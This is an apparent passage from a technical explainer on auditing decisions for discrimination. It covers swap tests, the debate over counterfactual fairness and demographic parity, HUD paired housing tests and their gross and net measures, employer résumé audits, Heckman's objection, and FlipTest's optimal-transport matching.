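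| Score without the bonus | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 46% | 30% |
| 55 to 59 | 4% | 20% |
| Below 55 | 50% | 50% |

The system accepts 50% of men and 30% of women. If the auditor changes the names on women's applications to men's names, 20% of the applications change from rejected to accepted, so the name accounts for the entire 20-point gap. If the auditor changes men's names to women's, only 4% change from accepted to rejected, so the other 16 points are due to differences in the applicants' characteristics. Both results are correct because the bonus for a man's name is the same for everyone, but a far larger share of women are close enough to the cutoff for it to change the decision.

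The sign of the effect can also change. In the earlier example, a man's name helped in engineering and hurt in nursing. If most real male applicants applied for engineering and most real female applicants for nursing, each group would do better, on average, with names typical of its own gender.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in hospital data by comparing deaths among men and women in intensive care across 139 patient subsets and five statistical models. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one part of the decomposition in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model, this happened in 76 subsets, but the reversal was significant at the 5% level in only 19 of them.

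In one subset, patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's mortality was 3.5 points higher than women's. Differences in condition at admission contributed +2.1 points to this gap when the researchers weighted them by how they predicted deaths among women, and −0.7 points when they weighted them by how they predicted deaths among men. The second figure was not significantly different from zero, so the two don't clearly contradict each other. Still, a doctor who saw only the second figure would not look for reasons why men arrive in worse condition, as the first suggests they do. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions, and warn that averaging them obscures the result when the signs differ. An auditor running a swap test on real applications should likewise report the results separately for people who started in each group.

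### Counterfactual fairness and parity

A swap test changes the name on Laura's résumé but keeps her employment gap. We could instead ask what the system would have decided if Laura had been a man, with whatever career she would then have had. Kusner and colleagues introduced this idea in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They call a predictor counterfactually fair if a person's prediction has the same distribution in the actual world and in one where their protected attribute was different.

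The test needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable affects the others. The analyst uses it to infer a person's background variables, such as ability, from the observed data. The analyst then changes the attribute, recalculates everything that depends on it, and runs the predictor again. Unlike a swap test, this procedure can detect a proxy, because the career break or the postcode may change along with the attribute. (Optimal transport, which the section on matching people across groups explains, is another way to change correlated features.)

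Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness achieves little that demographic parity doesn't. They observe that the background variables must be independent of the protected attribute, since otherwise a person's underlying merit would depend on race or sex. If a predictor gives each person the same result whichever group they belong to, and the background variables have the same distribution in both groups, then the predictions also have the same distribution in both, which is demographic parity.

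To show the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and treat its output as the background variable. A second predictor then repeats that value, so it doesn't change when the attribute does and is therefore counterfactually fair. In experiments on law-school data and two other datasets, they find that two simple methods for equalising groups' scores outperform three existing counterfactual methods on fairness, accuracy and speed.

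Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva accepts the first half in the special case where the predictor uses only background variables that are independent of the attribute. The first half can fail if the predictor also uses characteristics that precede the attribute, or if the definition counts only some causal routes as unfair.

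Silva rejects the second half with a counterexample. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve in each group, and a predictor reports how many standard deviations a person is above or below their own group's average. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Now suppose a member of group A scores two standard deviations above A's average. If the scores a person would get as a member of A and as a member of B are perfectly correlated, this person would also have scored two standard deviations above B's average as a member of B. If the correlation is 0.5, their expected score as a member of B is only one standard deviation above B's average, and the prediction would usually be different. Auditors can't estimate the correlation from the data, because no one takes the test as a member of both groups.

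This also identifies the weak point in Rosenblatt and Witter's construction. Calling a predictor's output a background variable doesn't make it a cause of anything in the world. They say that they are free to choose the causal model, and they acknowledge an earlier result that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the model. Their theorem therefore shows that the predictor would be fair under some causal model, but an auditor wants to know whether it is fair under the true one. Silva is right on that question, and the word "basically" in the title of Rosenblatt and Witter's paper overstates their result.

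The first half of the argument is more useful, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which it holds. The conditions allow sex to affect choice of department, and both to affect admission. They require that no hidden factor influences both sex and choice of department, or both sex and admission, and that the data are not a biased selection of applicants. Counterfactual fairness then implies parity, even if something unrecorded, such as state of residence, affects both choice of department and admission.

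In 1973 Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of men and 34.6% of women. Under these conditions, a gap that chance can't explain means that admissions were not counterfactually fair, even if every department treated men and women alike. Counterfactual fairness treats a woman's choice of a competitive department as an effect of her sex, so a gap that results from such choices counts as unfair. Anyone who thinks departments shouldn't be held responsible for applicants' choices needs a narrower definition. Changing the applicant's sex while keeping the department the same would provide one, and it is much closer to a swap test.

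Bhadane and colleagues examine several such definitions. If there are no hidden common causes, an analyst can test them by comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department. They conclude that if a hidden factor may affect both department and admission, the Berkeley data can't show whether the process was fair. Resubmitting the same applications with only the sex changed would have avoided this difficulty. They also note that the direct effect can cancel out when averaged over departments, just as a net difference can.

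Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) find in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity at every level of a background variable, such as a student's ability. They assume that an analyst can recover this variable from the observed features and the group. They also treat a counterfactual as a fresh draw, so a student with the same ability might have a better or worse year.

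This is stricter than overall parity, because opposite gaps at different ability levels can cancel, as they did between engineering and nursing. The practical difficulty is measuring ability. Generali Lince and colleagues assume the formula for recovering it is known, and if the formula is wrong, the analyst will compare the wrong people.

### Can an auditor change only race or sex?

Several legal scholars and philosophers object to swap tests altogether. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that it is wrong to model discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race with all else equal. Race, on this view, consists of social meanings and practices that also shape where people live, what their names are and how others treat them, so it can't be separated from those things. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu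 and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes the same argument about sex, and criticises causal diagrams that show it as a separate node with arrows to everything else.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the problem with a résumé. Suppose we change an applicant's race from Black to white but keep the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. The name and degree now have a different social meaning. If we change them too, we have altered more than race. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), raise the related questions of what exactly the analyst manipulates and which of the many possible counterfactual worlds is the relevant one.

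The usual reply is that an audit manipulates a cue, not a person. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that the relevant cause is the decision maker's perception of race. Weinberger prefers to say that the audit changes a signal, partly because we can recognise discrimination in a hiring test without knowing who on the committee perceived what, or when. His version suits software well because the auditor doesn't have to claim that a program perceives anything. Whether a name signals race is still partly a social and ethical question, and the choice of cue can affect the result, as the section on bias and noise explains.

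Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that a cue also changes how people see the rest of the case. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an experimenter shows people a woman waving a stick and moving her lips. Her movements are always the same, but people see a witch casting a spell if she has a pointed hat and warts, and a woman talking to herself if she doesn't. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite a psychological study in which people were more likely to regard a push as violent if the person who pushed was Black, and evidence that names associated with Black people prompt beliefs about income and criminal records. A researcher who removes the effect of those beliefs therefore removes part of the perception of race, while one who keeps it makes a judgement about which differences in treatment are wrong.

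Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers should state and defend such assumptions, not that tests of discrimination are impossible. Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action, so no causal estimate can identify it without a moral theory.

Others think causal models can survive the objection. Silva calls a common version of it an "old favorite zombie", because the fact that race has many components doesn't show that none of them can be a cause. Mossé and colleagues offer a more constructive answer with the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Nobody can make an object red without making it a particular shade, such as crimson, but the bird still pecks because the object is red. They treat race the same way, as a higher-level description of more specific features. A change of race is always a change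 in some of those features, and the analyst still has to judge which ones count and state that judgement explicitly.

The dispute affects the interpretation of a swap test more than its data. If 60 pairs in 1,000 favour the man's name and 30 favour the woman's, those counts are correct on any theory of what sex is. If a language model treats a career break as more serious under a woman's name, the name has changed how the model handles the rest of the case, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe, and most auditors would want to detect that. But the counts don't justify the claim that the auditor has isolated "the effect of sex" in general.

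Counterfactual fairness is more vulnerable because it requires knowing what Laura's whole life would have been like as a man. Weinberger notes that if someone had lived as a member of another race, their life would probably have been so different that they might never have applied for the job.

### When the decision should change

Sometimes a swap should flip the decision. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre usually counts as anaemia in a man but not in a woman. A diagnostic system that gives the same answer for both has made a mistake, but an ordinary flip rate would count it as a success. Comment moderation has the same problem with what Garg and colleagues call "asymmetric counterfactuals", where one version of a sentence is an insult and the other isn't.

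Some cases in admissions are less obvious. Silva discusses an example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic in which some law school applicants have a disability that halves the time they can study. Suppose two applicants have the same grades and only one has the disability. It is reasonable to think that this applicant would have done better without it and so deserves a higher score.

Silva shows that a counterfactually fair predictor can give that higher score. For instance, it could add the grades each person would get with the disability to the grades they would get without it. The disabled applicant's grades would have been at least as good without the disability, and the other applicant's would have been no better with it, so the disabled applicant's total is at least as high. A swap test that changed the disability field and held the grades fixed could then find a difference in favour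 of the disabled version. The predictor would fail that test because it uses this total, which is also why it passes the counterfactual test.

An auditor should therefore decide before the swap test which decisions should flip, and in which direction. The auditor should then count those cases separately, treating a failure to flip as an error and a flip in the wrong direction as a worse error.

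## Paired tests of human decision makers

An auditor can give software the same application twice and change only the name. A letting agent would notice if the same person came back with a new identity, so researchers who test people have to send two different visitors. Those visitors differ in more than race or sex, and they arrive at different times. The longest argument about how to allow for these differences concerns the national studies that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has run about every ten years since 1977.

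### How the housing tests work

Researchers pick a recently advertised home at random and send two testers, one white and one from a minority group, to ask the same agency about it. In *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) matched the testers on age and gender and assigned both finances that clearly qualified them for the home. Each tester separately recorded whether the agent offered an appointment, how many homes the agent mentioned and how many the agent showed.

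The tests cover only the start of a housing search. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) explains that testers can't legally put false information in a rental or loan application, so the tests can't show how their applications would have been treated.

For each outcome, the studies define two measures:

gross adverse treatment = share of tests in which the agent treats the white tester better

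net adverse treatment = gross adverse treatment − share of tests in which the agent treats the minority tester better

If white testers are group A, the gross measure is the A-favoured share and the net measure is the net difference. Despite its name, the gross measure counts differences in treatment in one direction only. The flip rate is the gross measure plus the share of tests that favour the minority tester. The meaning of "gross" also varies. The National Research Council's workshop report chapter *Developing a Model of Housing Discrimination* (2002) uses it first for one direction and then, in a model by the economist Joseph Altonji, for the sum of both.

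### Results from 2012

The 2012 study consisted of 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 for rentals and 3,209 for sales. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015) gives these results for Black and white renters. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Outcome | White tester did better (gross) | Black tester did better | Flip rate | Net |
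|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard of at least one available home | 3.0% | 2.1% | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Heard of more homes than the other tester | 27.5% | 18.5% | 46.0 | 9.0 |
| Saw more homes than the other tester | 16.9% | 14.1% | 31.0 | 2.8 |

Agents rarely told one tester that nothing was available while offering something to the other. But in almost half of the visits they told the two testers about different numbers of homes, and about 60% of those differences favoured the white tester. Agents mentioned an average of 1.83 homes to white testers and 1.63 to Black testers. The net measure for this outcome was 12.8 points for Hispanic renters and 8.8 for Asian renters, and the flip rate was about 45% for both.

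In the sales tests, differences in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Turner and colleagues compared the neighbourhoods in which agents showed homes to each tester. The white share of residents differed by an average of about 17 percentage points when the white tester saw whiter neighbourhoods than a Black or Asian partner, and by 14 to 15 points when the minority tester saw whiter ones. Across all tests, the neighbourhoods that agents recommended to white testers were less than 2 points whiter than those recommended to their partners.

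Two groups can also have similar gross figures but different net results. In a separate HUD study that used paired emails to landlords, heterosexual couples did better than gay male couples in 15.9% of tests and better than lesbian couples in 15.6%. The net difference was statistically significant only for the gay male couples.

### Changes since 1989

*Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* (Turner, Ross and colleagues, 2002) summarises each visit in the 2000 study with a "consistency" measure. A test counts as favouring the white tester if that tester did better on at least one item and the minority tester did better on none. Between 1989 and 2000, the gross share of such tests fell from 26.4% to 21.6% for Black renters, from 29.0% to 17.0% for Black homebuyers and from 26.8% to 19.7% for Hispanic homebuyers. It did not change significantly for Hispanic renters.

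The choice of measure can change which group appears worse off. Ross's *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* reports how often agents in 1989 told only one of the two testers that the advertised home was available. The gross figure was higher for Black renters than for Hispanic renters (17.2% against 15.5%), but the net figure was lower (5.5 points against 8.4).

The choice of measure can also change the apparent trend. According to Pitingolo and Ross, agents told Black and white renters about the same number of homes in 49% of tests in 2000 and 54% in 2012, so the flip rate fell by 5 points. But the net measure rose from 6.2 to 9.0 points. These figures imply that the share of tests favouring the white tester hardly changed, at about 28%, while the share favouring the Black tester fell from about 22% to 18.5%. Agents therefore favoured the white tester in a larger share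 of the tests where they treated the two differently.

This comparison needs some caution because people had moved from newspapers to websites in the meantime and HUD changed its methods to match. Turner and colleagues also found that most changes in their net measures between 2000 and 2012 were too small to distinguish from sampling error. They are more confident about the long-term decline in outright refusals, which were common for Black renters and homebuyers in 1977 and had become much rarer by 1989.

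Gross figures can rise for reasons unrelated to race. In a technical annex to the 2000 study, HUD notes that both testers met the same agent in 58.6% of sales tests in 1989 but only 27.0% in 2000. Two agents at the same firm may suggest different homes to the same buyer, and HUD gives this as a possible reason why differences in both directions became more common in the sales tests.

### Do the two measures bound the truth?

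Turner and colleagues describe the net measure as a lower bound on systematic discrimination and the gross measure as an upper bound. We can check this by splitting each kind of result in two. Let w be the share of tests in which race leads the agent to treat the white tester better, and m the share in which race leads the agent to treat the minority tester better. Let r and s be the shares in which chance alone favours the white tester and the minority tester. Then:

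gross = w + r

minority-favoured share = m + s

net = (w − m) + (r − s)

Chance differences arise when, for example, someone rents the flat between the two visits or a distracted agent forgets to mention it. They inflate the gross measure, which would be above zero even if no agent took account of race. If chance favours each tester equally often, r and s cancel and the net measure equals w − m, which can't be larger than w. The gross measure can't be smaller than w, so w would lie between 9.0% and 27.5% for the number of homes that agents mentioned to Black and white renters in 2012.

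The net measure equals w only if m is zero, which means that agents never favour a minority tester because of race. Ross gives a counterexample in which an agent withholds a home in a minority neighbourhood from a white tester because the tester is white. The minority tester sees more homes, and the net measure subtracts that test as if the difference were due to chance. An agency that kept white buyers out of Black neighbourhoods as often as it kept Black buyers out of white ones could have a net measure of zero, even though race affected every visit.

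The possible understatement is limited, since m can't exceed the minority-favoured share. Pitingolo and Ross use this argument to defend the net measure for basic access to housing. In just 2.1% of rental tests, only the Black tester heard of an available home, so the net measure can wrongly subtract very little. The argument is much weaker for the number of homes, where the minority-favoured share is 18.5%, and weaker still for sales, where the gross measure is often 30 to 40 points above the net one.

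Neither bound is guaranteed. Altonji pointed out that the net measure overstates discrimination if the testers differ by race in some way the researchers didn't control. If the white testers happened to be more confident or better dressed, r would exceed s, and the net measure could be larger than w. The gross measure can fail as an upper bound because chance sometimes hides discrimination. Suppose an agent plans to mention a flat only to white visitors, but someone rents it before the white tester arrives. Neither tester hears about it, so the test counts as equal treatment. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that the gross measure is "technically not an absolute upper-bound".

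Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The net measure directly estimates w − m, which is how much worse minority testers do on balance. It is probably too low as an estimate of w, which is how often agents disadvantage minority testers because of race. In 2012, Turner and colleagues put more weight on the net measure than earlier studies had, because they judged that gross figures contain a lot of random variation. That is a good reason to distrust the gross measure as an estimate of w, but it doesn't show that m is zero.

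### Sending a third tester

Researchers can measure chance differences in treatment directly by sending two testers of the same race to the same agent. In 2001 HUD's researchers tried this in Baltimore and Miami, with about 70 rental tests and 65 sales tests in each city. Ross had described a "sandwich" test, in which a minority tester visits between two white ones. Turner, Ross and colleagues (2003), in a supplement with the same title as the main report, explain that this order leaves the longest gap between the two white testers, which allows more time for random changes to affect how they are treated. The researchers therefore scheduled the same-race visits one after the other, at the end.

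They then compared how often the minority tester did better than the white tester with how often, in same-race pairs, the first tester did better than the second. If the minority testers' rate is much higher, some agents must be favouring them for reasons other than chance.

| Outcome | White tester did better | Minority tester did better | Same-race difference, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore: number of homes recommended | 31.4% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
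| Baltimore: invited to complete an application | 10.0% | 29.0% | 8.7% |
| Miami: saw homes similar to the advertised one | 12.3% | 1.4% | 11.0% |

The first row is typical of the rental results. Black testers heard about more homes than white testers exactly as often as one tester heard about more homes than the other when both were of the same race. Turner and colleagues conclude that most, if not all, treatment favouring minority testers is random and that the net measure is reasonable, though they call the results preliminary.

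The sample is too small to support much more than that. With 69 tests and shares of about 30%, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 18 points. The pilot could easily have missed systematic favouring of Black testers in 10% of visits, which would be larger than the net difference for Black renters in 2012.

The other two rows show the only rental outcomes with a statistically significant comparison, and they point to different problems. The rate at which Baltimore agents invited only the Black tester to apply was about three times what chance would explain, so m was probably well above zero for that outcome. The 10.0% rate is close to the chance rate of 8.7%, so few agents seem to have favoured white testers because of race.

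In Miami the usual net measure was 11 points in favour of white testers. Subtracting the same-race difference instead leaves about 1 point, so the supposed lower bound may be too high here. But the same-race figure may overstate chance differences between testers of different races. In an annex of preliminary results, HUD suggests that agents who know about fair housing enforcement may take more care when customers of different races visit in quick succession, which would make chance differences less common than between testers of the same race. With so many outcomes in each city, one or two significant results could also be due to chance.

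The third tester's results also cast doubt on the headline figures for 1989 and 2000. Turner and colleagues reported no net version of the consistency measure because they thought its strict definition made random results unlikely. Yet in the pilot's rental tests, one same-race tester did consistently better than the other in 18.8% of cases in Baltimore and 21.9% in Miami, again counting one direction only. Nationally in 2000, white renters were consistently favored over Black renters in 21.6% of tests and over Hispanic renters in 25.7%. Two cities are too few to establish the national rate of chance differences, but these results suggest that much of the headline figures may be noise, and that some of the fall since 1989 could be due to less noise.

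### Employers that favour different groups

Researchers have also used matched testers in hiring. Ross describes tests from around 1990 in which only the white applicant got an interview in 22% of Hispanic–white pairs and 9% of Black–white pairs. The net differences were 14 and 6 points, so Hispanic applicants did better than their white partners in about 8% of pairs and Black applicants in about 3%. With one pair per job, nobody can tell whether those employers preferred minority applicants or the result was luck.

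Sending many applications to each employer is much easier with fictitious résumés than with actors. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 large companies, up to about 1,000 per company. They assigned names at random and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant. With that many applications, they could estimate a signed gap for each company and how much of the variation between companies was not due to sampling error.

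Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with distinctively white names. The gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5% identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants.

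Across all 108 companies, men and women had almost the same contact rate, and the difference was not significant, so an auditor who looked only at the pooled results would have found no sex discrimination. But some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, more than the racial gap did. If the companies' gaps followed a bell curve centred on zero, the average size of the gap, in either direction, would be about 2.2 points, roughly as large as the average racial gap.

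This is probably the best evidence that opposite biases cancel out in people's real decisions, because chance can't explain the variation between companies. Industry explained about half of that variation, for both sex and race. Opposite biases between jobs can also cancel out in a company's average, as in the engineering and nursing example.

### Heckman's objection

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that paired tests can find discrimination where none exists, or miss it where it does. Researchers can match testers on experience and education, but employers also notice traits that the researchers didn't match. Even if these traits are equally good on average in both groups, they may vary more in one group than in the other.

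Suppose an employer hires anyone who scores at least 60, regardless of group. The unmatched traits add or subtract points, with an average of zero in both groups but a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B. If the scores follow a bell curve, the acceptance rates are:

| Score from matched credentials | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 16% |
| 70 | 98% | 84% |

Unusually good and unusually bad unmatched traits are both more common in group B. When an audit gives applicants weak credentials, they succeed only if their unmatched traits are unusually good, so a fair employer appears to favour B by 14 points. When it gives them strong credentials, they fail only if their unmatched traits are unusually bad, so the same employer appears to favour A by 14 points. Counting the two directions separately doesn't solve the problem, because the unmatched traits change the direction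 of the apparent bias.

Defenders of the housing studies reply that training and strict scripts limit such differences between testers. Ross cites analyses of housing tests that found no sign that testers' traits affected how they were treated, but he describes the evidence from employment tests as mixed.

Replacing testers with fictitious résumés removes only part of the objection. The employer may still assume that applicants from one group vary more, and may call back those with a good enough chance of meeting the standard. The table would then reflect the employer's guesses about fictitious applicants. Under Altonji's definition, this is discrimination because the employer is using race to draw conclusions about an applicant. But the size and direction of the discrimination would still depend on how strong the researchers made the résumés, so an audit that used résumés of only one quality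 might not generalise.

David Neumark (2012) proposed a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. If the résumés vary in quality, an analyst can see how sharply each group's callback rate rises as credentials improve. A flatter rise suggests more variation in the unmatched traits, and the analyst can use the two slopes to separate that effect from a difference in how employers treat the groups. When Neumark applied the method to an earlier résumé experiment, the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants remained. The method assumes that employers give at least some credentials the same weight for both groups, which could be false if, for example, they distrust a qualification when a Black applicant has it.

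Heckman also objected that a test of randomly chosen employers doesn't measure the discrimination that workers actually face. The National Research Council's *Defining Housing Discrimination* applies the same distinction to housing. People may avoid employers or agents with a bad reputation. The concentration that Kline and colleagues found makes this plausible, since an applicant who knew which companies to avoid could escape much of the disadvantage. Ross accepts that paired tests ignore such behaviour, but points out that data on final outcomes have the opposite weakness. If a homebuyer avoids a biased lender by paying more elsewhere, the records include the approved loan but not the reason it cost more.

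## Matching people across groups to test classifiers

Researchers in the housing tests matched two people by hand and sent them to the same agent. An auditor with a file of applicants and access to a classifier can match thousands of records by computer. Matching is most useful when the classifier never sees the protected attribute but uses features that vary with it, because changing only that attribute in a record cannot change the decision. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) describes a method that pairs each member of one group with a similar member of the other, then counts the pairs in which the classifier decides differently.

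### Finding a counterpart by optimal transport

Changing only one field in a person's record can produce an unlikely person. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) give the example of a man who concludes that as a woman he would be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg. Using body measurements from 247 men and 260 women, they find a better counterpart for "Bob", who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. She is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg, which puts her in roughly the same position among women as Bob has among men. According to *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026), methods of this kind aim for a counterpart who is realistic for the other group and differs as little as possible from the original person.

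Optimal transport is the mathematics of such matches. It looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, like moving a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort. For two samples of n people each, the answer is the one-to-one map f that minimises

average cost = (1/n) × sum of c(x, f(x))

where c is the cost of pairing two people. The auditor has to choose c. Black and colleagues add up the absolute differences in all features and square the total.

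Suppose three women have 1, 3 and 6 years of experience, and three men have 2, 5 and 9. Optimal transport with a squared-difference cost pairs them so that the sum of the squared differences in experience is as small as possible. It matches 1 with 2, 3 with 5, and 6 with 9, for a total of 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The woman with three years is closer to the man with two, but pairing them would leave the woman with one year to the man with five, and the total would rise to 26. With a single feature and squared differences, optimal transport always matches people by rank, so the second most experienced woman is paired with the second most experienced man.

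The exact map is slow to compute for large samples and covers only the people in them. It is also unstable. When Black and colleagues mapped a bell-curve distribution onto itself using samples of 500 points, the counterpart of one fixed point varied widely between samples.

They therefore approximate the map with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator G takes a woman's record and produces a man's record. The discriminator D tries to tell the generated men from real ones, and gives low scores to records that look real. The generator learns to minimise

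(1/n) × sum of D(G(x)) + (λ/n) × sum of c(x, G(x))

The first term falls as the generated men become more realistic, the second falls as the changes become smaller, and λ sets the balance between them. If the generated men reproduced the real sample exactly, minimising this quantity would give the exact optimal map. In practice they only resemble the real men, so each woman's counterpart is an invented person.

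### Flipsets and the parity theorem

The auditor runs the classifier on each woman and on her male counterpart. The positive flipset contains the women the classifier accepts while rejecting their counterparts, and the negative flipset contains the women it rejects while accepting their counterparts. If men are group A and women are group B, the positive flipset corresponds to the B-favoured pairs of a swap test and the negative flipset to the A-favoured pairs.

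Black and colleagues prove that, under an exact one-to-one map between samples of equal size, the two flipsets are equally large if and only if the classifier satisfies demographic parity on those samples. The proof uses the same algebra as for swap pairs. Pairs in which the classifier accepts both people cancel out, so the difference between the flipsets is the number of accepted women minus the number of accepted counterparts. The map uses every man exactly once, so the accepted counterparts are simply the accepted men. Therefore

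positive flipset − negative flipset = accepted women − accepted men

and one side is zero exactly when the other is. If the classifier in the small example accepts anyone with at least five years of experience, it accepts one woman and two men. The woman with three years is in the negative flipset, the positive flipset is empty, and both sides equal −1.

The proof does not require the map to be optimal. De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021), in *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications*, prove the same identity for any map that carries one group's distribution onto the other's. An auditor could pair women with men at random and get the same net figure, though with many more flips. The net figure therefore adds no information to the parity gap, but matching does show how many people are in each flipset and who they are.

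The one-to-one condition matters. If each woman in the example is matched with the man closest to her in experience, the women with one and three years are both matched with the man with two, and the woman with six is matched with the man with five. The classifier then gives both members of every pair the same decision, although it accepts a third of the women and two thirds of the men. AWS's metric compares each person with similar members of the other group. This matching is not one-to-one, so the theorem does not cover the metric.

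An auditor can also match only people with the same true outcome, such as qualified women with qualified men. If the two flipsets are the same size among the qualified, the groups have equal true positive rates. If this also holds among the unqualified, the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

FlipTest produces a "transparency report" for each flipset to suggest why decisions differ. The report gives the average difference in each feature between the people in the flipset and their counterparts, and how consistently the difference has the same sign. It lists the features with the largest differences first.

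The ranking can be misleading. De Lara and colleagues describe two groups that differ by 4 units on one feature and 2 on another, and a classifier that uses only the second. Every person differs from their counterpart by exactly 4 and 2, so the report ranks the unused feature first. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average difference across everyone, whether or not they are in the flipset. In this example, that leaves zero for both features, which correctly indicates that the report can't show which feature the classifier uses.

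### Results of the tests

Black and colleagues tried the method on a hiring model, a policing model and a law school model. They also ran a control in which an exact map would find no flips, given enough data. The table counts people who did worse or better than their generated counterparts. For the law school model, the total is the 1,008 Black applicants used to train the generator.

| Test | People mapped | Did worse | Did better | Flip rate | Net, in points |
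|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 10,000 women | 715 | 1,215 | 19.3% | 5.0 in favour of women |
| Policing | 41,560 Black subjects | 1,290 | 4 | 3.1% | 3.1 against Black subjects |
| Law school | 1,008 Black applicants | 835 | 0 | 83% | 83 against Black applicants |
| Control | 10,000 points | 148 | 167 | 3.2% | 0.2 |

The hiring data are synthetic and have two features, work experience and hair length. A learning method designed to equalise hiring rates produced a model that hired 27% of men and 30% of women. By the usual parity measures that is a fairly even result, yet almost a fifth of the women got a different decision from their counterparts. (Pairing women and men at random would have produced flips in about 41% of pairs.)

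The two flipsets had different causes. The 1,215 favoured women had much longer hair than their counterparts, by 1.6 standard deviations, and slightly less experience. The 715 disfavoured women had much less experience than their counterparts, by 1.3 standard deviations, and slightly longer hair. The model gave the two features similar weights, 1.4 for hair and 1.2 for experience. Its reward for long hair offset the men's greater experience and brought the hiring rates together. Most employers could defend the use of experience but not of hair length, so the larger flipset is more troubling. The reward for long hair also hurt short-haired women, who were common among the 715.

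For the policing test, Black and colleagues built bias into the classifier themselves. They used Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a set of arrest data for predicting who will be involved in violent crime as a victim or perpetrator. Their classifier used only age and the number of narcotics arrests, which is weakly correlated with race. Since a "positive" decision means high risk, the positive flipset contains the people the classifier disadvantaged. Of the 3,683 Black subjects whom the classifier rated high-risk, 1,290 had low-risk white counterparts. Of the 37,877 whom it rated low-risk, only 4 had high-risk counterparts. The transparency report correctly ranked narcotics arrests first.

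In the control, both groups had the same distribution of the three features that the classifier could use, and differed only in three others. The classifier flipped 167 cases one way and 148 the other. McNemar's statistic for that split is 1.1, well within the range of chance. The flip rate was almost the same as in the policing test, so comparing flip rates alone would not distinguish a deliberately biased model from the method's own errors, but the direction of the flips clearly does.

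The control gives only a rough estimate of the error in the other tests. It used different data, and Black and colleagues trained its classifier on random labels to give it an irregular boundary, which should exaggerate any errors in the map. The control's flipsets contain 1.7% and 1.5% of all cases. Black and colleagues describe each as about 3% of the data, but that is a share of the cases in each predicted class.

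The law school model predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. It used race, gender, undergraduate grades and the score on the LSAT, an admissions test. It predicted that no Black applicant would succeed, so none could do better than a white counterpart, and the negative flipset contains only the white counterparts who were predicted to succeed. In this case FlipTest gives little more than a parity gap.

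Black and colleagues also made counterparts with the causal model from Kusner and colleagues' work on counterfactual fairness, and found 811 flips instead of 835, again all in one direction. They take this to suggest that FlipTest can give nearly the same results without a causal model. The similar counts are weak evidence for that, because two methods could pair the applicants quite differently and still produce white counterparts who pass equally often. The transparency reports are stronger evidence, since LSAT scores rank above grades in both.

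### Errors in the approximate map

The theorem requires the counterparts to be the actual men in the sample, but the hiring test used generated ones, so its results can differ from what the theorem predicts. The model hired about 30% of the women and 27% of the men, a gap of 3 points, but the difference between 1,215 and 715 is 500 women in 10,000, or 5 points. This net figure implies that the model hired only about 25% of the generated counterparts, so the extra 2 points come from the generator. A significance test would not reveal this error, because a generator that makes the men slightly too weak does so for the whole sample.

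Black and colleagues suggest checking the maps by training a second generator in the opposite direction. If both maps were exact, the second would reverse the first, and the two net figures would be equal as percentages. For hiring, the men-to-women map produced 1,075 flips in favour of women and 774 in favour of men, a net of 3.0 points. The appendix table that lists these counts appears to swap the positive and negative labels in the hiring row. The next table extends the comparison, using the generators' training samples as the totals for policing and the law school.

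| Test | Favoured group | Net, original map | Net, reverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Policing | White subjects | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Law school | White applicants | 83 | 61 |

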